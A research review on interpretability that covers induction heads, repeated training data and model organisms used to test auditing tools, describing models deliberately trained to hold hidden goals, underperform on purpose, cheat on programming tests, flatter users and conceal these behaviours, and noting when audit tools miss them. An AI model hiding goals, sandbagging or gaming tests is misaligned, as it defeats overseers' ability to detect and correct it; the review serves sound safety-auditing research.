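### How much in-context learning they explain

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, so the typical probability of the correct token was about 1.5 times as high at the later position. Induction heads formed at the same time. Removing them from small models without MLP layers eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had only correlational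 evidence for their hypothesis that induction heads also provide most in-context learning in large models.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two kinds of attention heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The models were given few-shot tasks, in which the prompt contains some examples, such as countries with their capitals, and the model has to answer a new case. The two kinds were induction heads and function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples have in common. Some heads scored highly as both kinds, so when Yin and Steinhardt removed one kind, they kept the strongest heads of the other.

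In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. But when Yin and Steinhardt instead measured the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more in most of the larger models. The original finding therefore transferred for the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, but not for few-shot learning, which is what most people mean by in-context learning.

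Induction heads still matter for tasks that are close to copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without them but stayed above chance.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, and suggested that induction helps models learn the more complex mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested how much models depend on induction to do this. They trained a one-billion-parameter model but ignored its loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, about 32% of the total. After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy,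 compared with 93.7% for a model trained normally. When they instead ignored the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, accuracy was 93.5%.

By the end of training, this model scored 19.5% on 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples in the prompt shared the right answer, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%. It still developed function-vector heads. It also kept a few weak induction heads, which may have helped, but it did not need strong ones to form suddenly.

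### What makes induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the amount of text a model needs before induction heads form is about

574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 tokens

where B is the number of sequences in each training update and C is the length of a sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens. The number of parameters is not in the formula, which held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The timing of this mechanism therefore depends on how developers train the model, and a small model can predict it for a much larger one.

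Induction heads were stronger when more of the training sequences repeated a pair of tokens, and they did not form when sequences had 16 tokens or fewer. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that a small share of the training samples had a disproportionate influence on the induction heads of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model.

How developers build a model also affects how much it relies on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models that each apply 36 layers to a text. One started with four layers and grew by copying some of its own layers during training. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended from just two heads in the original four layers. Removing induction heads damaged this model and the looped model more than the conventionally trained one. In all three,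 function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks.

Repetition within a text encourages a model to copy from its context, but when a whole text is repeated during training, the model can learn to predict it from memory instead. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025), both kinds of repetition helped small transformers learn sooner to attend to the few tokens that matter, which an induction head also has to do. But repeating the same material across training examples helped only temporarily and increased the risk of overfitting.

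### The same architecture with and without overfitting

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, come closest to a controlled comparison of overfit and ordinary language models. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens. The control models received only unique text. For the others, a fixed share of the training tokens, often 10%, came from a small set of repeated texts. That 10% could be 1% of the data repeated 10 times, 0.1% repeated 100 times or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times.

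The damage was greatest in the middle of this range. When Hernandez and colleagues repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text about as well as an ordinary model half its size (400 million parameters in the abstract, nearly 340 million in the main text). The damage peaked where the loss on the repeated text approached zero, which suggests that memorization caused it.

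A rough calculation by Hernandez and colleagues shows why training would favour such a bad trade. The 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model half its size has about 2.2. If memorizing the repeated text brings its loss to zero but makes the model as bad as the smaller one on everything else, the average training loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training rewards memorization even though the model gets worse on new text. The model cannot memorize a very large repeated set, and memorizing a tiny one takes up little of its capacity.

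Repeated training data harmed copying more than overall performance. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving the models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book 11 times in a row. They expressed each result as the size of the ordinary model that would perform equally well. The table shows the damage when repeated text made up 3% of the training tokens and was repeated the most harmful number of times.

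| Measure | Reduction in equivalent model size |
|---|---|
| Loss on new text | At most 1.15 times |
| Copying the paragraph | Up to 3 times |
| Prefix matching | 1.47 times on average, but 2 times in another passage |

The paper also describes the average damage to prefix matching as a 32% reduction, or a factor of 1.47, and does not explain the figure of 2. By either figure, repetition damaged prefix matching more than it damaged loss on new text. This was true only when repeated text was a fairly small share of the training data, whereas copying was disproportionately damaged at every share Hernandez and colleagues tested. They call the prefix-matching results less conclusive.

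Smaller models trained on repeated text were also worse at copying from their context. One two-layer model gave the correct ending of the second "Dursley" a probability of 10%, compared with 92% in the control model. For the invented word "unDursleyish", it gave the same ending a probability of 0.4%, compared with 68% in the control. When half of the training tokens were repeated, the worst-affected two-layer model got no better at predicting a paragraph, however many copies of it came before.

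Hernandez and colleagues suggest that in this last model, the pressure to memorize replaced the induction head with a head that stores associations between particular tokens, such as "Pot" and "ter". But when they traced the contributions of individual heads in two-layer models, they could not clearly tell whether the induction head had become less active or other heads were interfering with it. One-layer models, which have no induction heads, also became worse at copying names, so damage to induction heads cannot explain all of the loss in copying.

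An experiment by Kapl and colleagues shows more directly that memorization can displace the use of context. They gave small transformers eight labelled images and asked for the label of a ninth. When each kind of image kept the same label throughout training, the networks first learned to use the examples in the prompt, then gradually got worse at this as they memorized the labels. When the labels changed in every sequence, so that memorizing them was useless, accuracy rose to almost 100%. The grown and looped networks kept more of their ability to use context than an ordinary network with the same number of layers.

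These results mean that model size alone does not determine whether a finding transfers. A model can have a weaker version of a mechanism than another model with the same architecture because it overfitted a small part of its data. Someone who studied only the worst-affected two-layer model might conclude that two-layer models do not develop useful induction heads, although ordinary training reliably produces them. A study of a circuit should therefore report both the model's size and how often its training data was repeated.

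### Repetition when new text runs short

Repeated data matters more now because computing power for training is growing faster than the supply of high-quality text. Developers increasingly reuse text, and even carefully cleaned datasets contain some duplicates. Several studies from 2026 measure how much repetition harms models.

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the main experiment of Hernandez and colleagues with newer models and matched the amount of training text to each model's size. Repeated tokens again made up 10% of the training data, and an intermediate number of repeats was again the most harmful. For a model with 344 million parameters, training without repetition could have reached the same loss as the worst case with 67% of the computing power. The most harmful number of repeats fell from about 1,400 for a model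 with 34 million parameters to about 155 for the largest model.

A similar peak in loss appears when a simple linear regression, which has no attention heads, is fit to duplicated data. A rise in loss after repetition is therefore not evidence that induction heads are damaged. To find out whether they are, researchers have to measure the heads directly.

Repeating the whole dataset a few times does much less harm. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. Training on one part of the data several times before moving to the next was worse than spreading the repeats out.

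Training settings can reduce the harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe overfitting as an addition to the loss of

P × R × N / U

where R is the number of extra passes through the data, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of unique tokens. Doubling the size of the model therefore doubles the penalty unless the unique data also doubles. P depends on the training settings. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced it by about 70%, so a model could make about three times as many extra passes for the same penalty.

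Changing the input also helps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines strong weight decay with extra training on partly masked text, and estimates that the masking was worth about 1.3 times as much unique data. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with 150 million parameters on only 75 million tokens. The model's loss on new text was lowest after 16 passes and then rose steadily. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones delayed the minimum to 28 passes and reduced it.

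All five of these studies measured loss, and some also measured benchmark scores, but none examined attention heads or other internal mechanisms. A lower loss does not show which mechanisms improved, and Hernandez and colleagues did not vary weight decay, so these results do not establish whether strong weight decay protects induction heads. It might, since in grokking it favours general circuits over memorizing ones. Measuring prefix matching and copying in models trained on the same repeated data with different weight decay would test this.

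### When repetition improves a model

Heavy repetition can help in fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training Olmo3-7B on worked solutions with long chains of thought, using the same number of updates. Training for 128 epochs on 400 examples gave scores 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science benchmarks than training for one epoch on 51,200 examples.

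The gains levelled off once the model could predict almost every token of its training examples. Its loss on other examples of the same kind kept rising, which would normally count as overfitting. Part of the improvement came from learning to finish answers. Models that had seen each example once finished 24% of the time, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Too much repetition could still do harm, as the average score of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29.1% after 8 passes and fell to 12.4% after 128.

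Kopiczko and colleagues did not find what causes the benefit of repetition and leave the question open. They started from pretrained models, so the repeated examples may mostly have taught the models when to use abilities they already had. If so, memorizing 400 examples would do little damage to general circuits, but they did not compare the circuits before and after fine-tuning.

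## Models narrowly fine-tuned to test safety tools

Training on a few hundred repeated examples can make a pretrained model better at mathematics. Safety researchers use similar training to deliberately give models unwanted habits, false beliefs or hidden goals, then test whether interpretability tools can find them.

Researchers test tools on models with planted behaviors, called model organisms, because they know what the tools should find. If a tool finds no hidden goal in a commercial chatbot, the model may have none, or the tool may have missed it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier tests of this kind. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden goal. In the other, the models' answers alone were not enough to identify which models were underperforming on purpose.

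Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training the model either on conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, or on invented documents, such as news articles and reports, that describe the behaviour or treat a false fact as true. For each behaviour in AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used either 6,000 conversations, half of them ordinary, or 40,000 documents.

These models can be large, with 70 billion parameters in the main AuditBench experiments, but the planted behaviour may still be overfit. A tool that finds a planted behaviour might not find one that arose in ordinary training.

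Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, give an example of this problem, a test of auditing methods that was too easy. Slocum had planted false facts in models for the test, but the models sometimes mentioned them in only loosely related conversations. Two other researchers used the logit lens to read the false facts from the activations before anyone had asked a relevant question.

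### A trace on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed this observation into a method. They run a model from before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 web texts, which have nothing to do with the planted behaviour. They record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. For each of the five positions, they calculate

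δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

where h is the activation. Differences that depend on a particular text mostly cancel out in the average, so δ is a shift that fine-tuning has added almost everywhere.

They interpret δ in two ways. First, they convert it into tokens, either with the logit lens or by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model output tokens for what the activation represents. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". Second, they steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it generates text. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered output of a model trained to express a love of cats included a "cozy cat coffee". Steering a model trained on risky financial advice produced recommendations for high-growth stocks.

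Minder and colleagues tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from documents. Six had been trained on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, which also made them misaligned in other ways. Another six had been trained to play a game in which they gave hints about a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning.

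They then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both versions of the model. A comparison agent could send prompts but had no access to δ.

| Agent | Identified the broad objective | Identified specific details |
|---|---|---|
| With δ, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With δ, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
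| Without δ, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues summarize this as more than twice as good on the broad objective and over 30 times better on the details. The second ratio is unstable because the comparison agent almost never got the details right. With a weaker version of GPT-5, the figures were 60% and 6%, which is still a large advantage but a ratio of only ten.

Ordinary chat training left little or no such trace in three models, and training to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images left a weak one. Yet when Minder and colleagues calculated δ from versions of the models from before chat training, the agent still identified the planted facts about as well. So in these measurements, brief narrow training hides the effects of the much broader training before it.

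The comparison with chat training is flawed because the method works best when the training texts share a subject that a few words can name, and chat data has no such subject. Chat training might also add a constant shift that doesn't translate into words that reveal what the training was about. Minder and colleagues also lacked the original chat data, so they used a similar public dataset to judge relevance.

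### Evidence for overfitting

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss on them by representing cakes all the time, which should raise its loss on other text.

To test this, they undid the shift while the fine-tuned model processed text. If u is δ scaled to length 1, they replaced each activation with

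h_new = h_after + [(h_before − h_after) · u] u

This replaces the part of the activation along δ with the corresponding part from the earlier model and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose activations have two dimensions and δ points along the first. If h_before is (1, 3) and h_after is (5, 2), the new activation is (1, 2).

In all three models Minder and colleagues tested, the replacement raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary web text, it lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, as the overfitting explanation predicts. In the Gemma model it raised the loss slightly, but so did replacements along unrelated directions. They think this model had changed so much that mixing in any earlier activations disrupted it.

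This is good evidence that the shift helps with one kind of text and hurts with others. But it differs from the overfitting in the digit network of Pearce and colleagues, which memorized particular strings. A constant representation of cakes would probably also help with new documents about cakes. Measuring the effect on such documents would help distinguish a model that memorized particular examples from one that adapted too much to one subject. Minder and colleagues compared only the fine-tuning documents with general web text, and their results fit excessive adaptation better than memorization. They connect the trace to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier.

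### Mixing in unrelated text

If the trace comes from a lack of variety, adding variety should weaken it. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding up to 80,000 ordinary web texts to the same 40,000 documents. Even 4,000 web texts weakened the trace substantially. With 40,000, the agent no longer reliably identified even the broad objective.

Mixing also made some models learn the false facts less well. In the Llama model, the smallest amount of mixed-in data removed the trace, but also part of the model's belief in the facts. Qwen and Gemma lost much less of that belief. Training on fewer documents involved the same trade-off. For the models trained on bad advice, mixing in ordinary conversations weakened the trace but left most of the misalignment in place.

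Other tools can still detect the fine-tuning when its data is mixed with web text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's logits before and after fine-tuning, instead of its activations. It lists the tokens whose logits rose most at each position in ordinary text, then counts which tokens appear most often in these lists. This revealed more relevant tokens than the method of Minder and colleagues at every mixing ratio, including two parts web text to one part fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues found that tokens became more informative in later layers, so their choice of the middle layer may explain part of the difference.

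Kocher and colleagues also grouped the tokens that tended to rise together in a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments. One group was about baking, another was about code, and a third consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. These headings are unrelated to the false facts about cakes, so a tool can score well by recovering the format of the training data, which a behaviour learned in ordinary training would not share.

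### One behaviour planted in seven ways

If a test's result depends on such accidents, the result should change when the same behaviour is planted differently. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 models based on OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They planted three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food when discussing food, and mentioning submarines when discussing the military.

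The researchers used three kinds of training on finished models: example conversations, synthetic documents, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. They ran each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, giving six methods. For the seventh, they repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's original training but changed some of its data, for example by rewriting preferred answers about food to favour Italian dishes. This integrated training simulates a case where a developer's ordinary data happens to encourage the behaviour.

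A model that mentions submarines constantly is easier to catch than one that does so occasionally, whatever the tool. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the models showed each behaviour about equally often. These are the results for the OLMo models:

| Behaviour | Before training | After training, across methods |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about cakes | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% |
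| Preference for Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Submarines in military contexts | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% |

The last row leaves out the models trained on documents about submarines, which Szablewski and colleagues excluded from their main results. An AI investigator could often guess the OLMo versions' behaviour from their answers to unrelated questions, without access to their activations.

They tried four tools: steering with activation differences, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens (a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers) and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They left out sparse autoencoders, which gave too little signal.

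The tools gave very different results for models that behaved alike. With activation oracles and steering, the integrated models were the hardest or second hardest to read for essentially every behaviour and both base models. The logit lens was an exception for Italian food. The ranking of the other training methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the base model. Changing only how the researchers generated the submarine data also changed the results. Shuffling the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the cake models, which were hard to read anyway.

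Differences between the three behaviours are difficult to interpret because Szablewski and colleagues made the integrated data differently for each. They generated new answer pairs for cakes, rewrote existing ones for Italian food and adapted pairs from another dataset for submarines. A preference might be harder to detect than a false belief, or the difference might come from how the data was made.

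### Copying a behaviour from another model

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers. Most of the teachers were models from the main experiment, and each student used the other base model. Activation oracles usually had much more trouble with the students:

| Model | Behaviour identified with activation oracles |
|---|---|
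| Trained directly, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly with integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Student of a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a model trained with DPO | 5.6% |

The students showed the behaviours about as often as their teachers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the students' training data was more natural because it consisted of the teachers' usual answers instead of specially written texts. This would remove accidental signs such as the capitalized headings.

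The students were also narrowly fine-tuned. Researchers trained a finished model on transcripts of a particular behaviour, yet the behaviour was often almost unreadable. This matters for the overfitting explanation because it shows that narrow training alone is not enough to leave a clear trace.

Mixing in unrelated data also had a less reliable effect than Minder and colleagues reported. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the behaviour harder to identify in two and easier in two, and it made almost no difference in four. One possible reason is that Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength of the behaviour, while Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed and let the belief weaken. The weaker belief could explain the Llama result, but less of the change in Qwen and Gemma, which kept more of their belief. The unrelated data may also have been less varied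 than intended, because Szablewski and colleagues later found many duplicates in one of their main sources.

Nobody has yet isolated overfitting as the cause of these differences. Integrated training simultaneously makes the planted examples a smaller part of the data, mixes them with more varied examples, and introduces the behaviour earlier in training. A more direct test would be to plant the same behaviour in several models, varying the number of passes through the same documents while ensuring that the models show the behaviour equally often. Researchers could then check whether the tools do better on the models with the largest gap between their loss on those documents and their loss on new documents about the same subject.

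The models in this study were also very small by current standards, and training a model to like submarines is a poor proxy for training it to deceive. Larger models may store a harmful goal differently. But a few clear examples are enough to show that the same behaviour can be easy or hard to read depending on how researchers planted it, and the study provides many.

### Side effects that change the test

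*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that researchers should also check what else their training has changed. The paper examines 80 small models that other researchers had trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. One had learned to produce a single word, so it gave no reasons even when asked. An auditor who fails to get an explanation from such a model learns little about models that can still hold a conversation.

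They also re-tested 19 of the models from the Lottery study. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more easily the logit lens revealed its planted behaviour (rank correlation 0.76). If damage from narrow training made behaviours readable, one would expect a negative correlation, though a correlation across 19 models cannot establish the cause.

Wang and colleagues planted biased medical decisions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, in a new set of 8-billion-parameter models. They trained the models only on which answer to choose. Even without any unrelated data in the training, Minder and colleagues' method found almost no trace of the bias, probably because the models had never learned to write documents about it. The link with general ability also varied. Models with the racial bias revealed more of it if they had kept more of their medical knowledge,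 while models with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their ability to chat.

These results lead to conflicting advice. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data by default, because their models picked up its style. With one dataset, 11.1% of the models' written reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5% before. They prefer DPO, followed by moving the weights part of the way back:

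W = (1 − q) × W_before + q × W_after

When q was 0.8, one model with an age bias showed the bias as often as before and became more like the original model in other respects. When q was 0.6 or lower, the bias became too weak. The medical models had no readable trace for mixing to remove, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

### Larger models that hide their behaviour

AuditBench tests tools on behaviours closer to those that worry safety researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and cheating on programming tests. They trained each behaviour into some copies with conversations and into others with documents. Many of the models disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained some only on rewritten answers that hid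 the behaviour, and others also on the original disclosures as examples of what to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two methods at each stage gave 56 models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. With ordinary chat alone, its guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. With this tool, a second AI writes the openings of many texts, and the model continues them without the usual chat format.

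Tools that use a model's internal activations helped mainly with the easiest group, the models that were trained on documents and had learned only from the rewritten answers. They raised that group's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for the corresponding models trained on conversations. For models that had also learned from the confessions, success was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than without them.

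The success of text completion may depend on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours. It worked best on models trained on documents, reaching 86.6% in the easiest group, and those models had practised continuing documents. Another tool makes the model write the user's side of a conversation. It exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, because the invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic, as the users in the training data had. Tools that need only a model's output can therefore benefit from traces of narrow training as much as tools that read activations can.

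Even a tool that finds good evidence may not help the agent. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and success fell to 22.3%. A failure in AuditBench can therefore come from how the agent uses a tool as well as from how well the tool reads the model.

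Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that a language model could describe the differences between two models about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned activation oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts, even though the concepts can still be read from the activations. A failed reading may therefore be caused by the oracle rather than the model being studied.

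### Reasons to keep using these models

Cloud and Slocum, who warned about narrow fine-tuning, also give reasons to keep studying it. Companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune models on their own data, so some models in use are narrow fine-tunes. An auditor with access to such a model from before and after fine-tuning could apply the method of Minder and colleagues directly. A future model with a hidden goal might also represent that goal in situations where it is irrelevant, much as the cake models represent cakes. Finally, researchers who understand a phenomenon well enough to predict when it will occur can study it in a narrow experiment without assuming that all training works the same way.

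Planted behaviours also help researchers find tools that don't work. Honesty steering reduced the agent's success across AuditBench, which is a good reason not to rely on that version of it. A failure on a single model is weaker evidence against a tool, because models that look more natural are not always harder to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing every tool on models that were trained in several ways but show the behaviour equally strongly, including distilled students as difficult cases.

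Such tests would still not cover behaviours that models acquire in pretraining. Szablewski and colleagues expect these to be harder to detect, but they changed only one late stage of training. Their strongest results generally came from comparing a model with a reference version, but an auditor may not have a version of a frontier model from before an unwanted behaviour appeared.

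## What a toy-model finding supports about a frontier model

An auditor who has no earlier version of a frontier model for comparison has to rely partly on what researchers have found in other models. This is an argument by analogy:

1. Model A does a task with a certain mechanism.
2. Models A and B are alike in certain respects.
3. Models that are alike in those respects do the task with the same mechanism.
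4. Therefore, model B does the task with that mechanism.

Researchers usually support the first premise with interventions on model A, and the second is often easy to check. The third, which often goes unstated, applies the universality hypothesis to a particular case. Llama-3.1-8B and the networks that learn modular addition are all transformers that represent repeating quantities as points on circles, but Llama does not add months by rotating around its circle of months.

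Evidence for the third premise has to come from more than one model. But according to Biderman and colleagues, most circuit analyses cover a single model, and often a single checkpoint. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they typically don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 Medium or in a copy trained from a different random start.

The premise is also stronger if there is a reason why training would produce the mechanism. For induction heads, Trott's reason is that all language models train to predict the next token, and tracking earlier sequences of tokens is an intuitive way to do that. The circles in the modular addition network have no comparably direct connection to predicting text.

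Safety conclusions inherit any weakness in the third premise. Suppose a tool finds the hidden aim in 90% of model organisms and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models. An auditor who thinks there is a 10% chance that a frontier model has a hidden aim runs the tool, and it finds nothing. The chance of a hidden aim is now

0.1 × (1 − d) / [0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9 × 0.9]

where d is the share of hidden aims in frontier models that the tool would detect. If d is 90%, as in the model organisms, the chance falls to 1.2%. If d is only 30%, the chance is still 8%, so the auditor has learned very little.

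Evidence that a behaviour depends on the same kind of weights as memorized passages do in other models also doesn't by itself show that the behaviour is only recall, because other abilities can depend on such weights too. When Merullo and colleagues removed narrowly used weights from OLMo-2, the model lost much of its arithmetic as well as its memorized text. So if a model writes about resisting shutdown, its developer would need more than this evidence to conclude that it is reciting science fiction.

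### Explanations that fail on new data

An explanation that holds on the data researchers used can fail on other data, even for the same model. An attention head's pattern depends on how well the query, a list of numbers at the current position, matches the key, a list at each earlier position. Researchers often reduce these lists to a few dimensions to make them easier to interpret. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a transformer simplified this way still behaves like the original.

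Researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and measured how well they predicted closing brackets. Reducing the second layer's queries and keys to four dimensions barely changed the predictions for bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original networks were still nearly perfect, but the simplified ones often gave different answers. The original networks also got about 75% of predictions right on more deeply nested strings. A simplified version with eight dimensions did badly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

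A researcher who relied on the four-dimensional version would underestimate how well the network generalizes, but another simplification would lead them to overestimate it. The second layer already puts almost all its attention on one bracket, so Friedman and colleagues made it put all its attention there. This version matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting.

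Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplified heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially when the model had to close a bracket or repeat a name. When they simplified one head that appears to be an induction head, the model's predictions for repeated names agreed with the original's 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on another language. More deeply nested Java functions showed no such gap, so the failures depend on how the new data differs from the training data.

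In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a network's behaviour on new data from its activations on familiar data. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules gave the same label to every training string. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. The rules give different labels to "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but does not nest properly.

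All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training, but they differed on strings for which the counting and nesting rules give different answers. Some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few one-layer networks trained without weight decay classified these new strings by their first bracket alone, although that method could not have produced their accuracy on the held-out strings.

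Some networks had an attention head that distinguished positions where the string so far had more closing brackets than opening ones. Networks with such a head on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new ones, so Li and colleagues could use the attention pattern to predict which rule a network would follow. They then tested whether the pattern caused the behaviour by making the networks attend equally to all earlier positions.

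The effect of removing a head's pattern depended on the type of head. Some heads always favoured the positions that break the nesting rule, and removing their pattern made networks follow the rule less often. A more common type favoured either those positions or the others, depending on how the string ended. Removing this pattern made networks follow the rule more often, so the pattern interfered with the rule, even though its presence was a good sign that a network followed the rule.

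The intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A component that seems unimportant on familiar strings can therefore matter a lot on new strings.

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should also judge interpretations by how well they predict behaviour on unseen data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that reproducible findings are not enough to justify an intervention. For example, a translation model might rely on gender directly or use profession as a proxy. Researchers need cases where these explanations make different predictions to know which one to act on. But Li and colleagues could tell what an attention pattern usually means because they had hundreds of networks trained on the same task. A developer with one frontier model has no such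 comparison group.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions to decide how much a finding supports. They apply it to a model that refuses harmful requests but sometimes answers a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training.

| Question | What a positive answer supports | What it does not support |
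|---|---|---|
| Do the activations in a layer correlate with refusal? | Researchers can read refusal from that layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
| Would a particular change have made the model refuse a jailbreak that it answered? | The change would have worked in that run | The change would work on other prompts |

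Several explanations may fit the same evidence. Joshi and colleagues compare them to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, so only a magnet can show which one is magnetized. Similarly, researchers cannot find separate representations of sentiment and topic using a dataset in which the two always change together. The evidence that language models add with the Clock algorithm also fits the Pizza algorithm.

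All three rows of the table concern the model researchers tested, so a claim about another model needs further assumptions, even if an intervention supports the original finding. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they used, and under what conditions the conclusion should transfer. They also recommend methods that provably recover the right variables under certain assumptions, but acknowledge that those assumptions may not hold once a model is in use.

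### Which parts of a finding transfer

Part of a finding can transfer, because Trott distinguishes five respects in which components can correspond. In the Pythia models, attention to the preceding token grew along almost the same curve in different training runs of same-size models (average correlation 0.99) and across model sizes (0.95). Larger models developed it slightly earlier and more strongly. A researcher who had studied only the 14-million-parameter model could therefore predict which checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter model to examine, but would still have to search for the right layer.

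One objection is that two components are the same if they do the same job, whatever their timing or position. Trott agrees that function is probably the only match strictly required, but argues that other matches increase confidence that the components are the same. Another objection is that automated tools could map each new model directly. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory to explain what those maps have in common.

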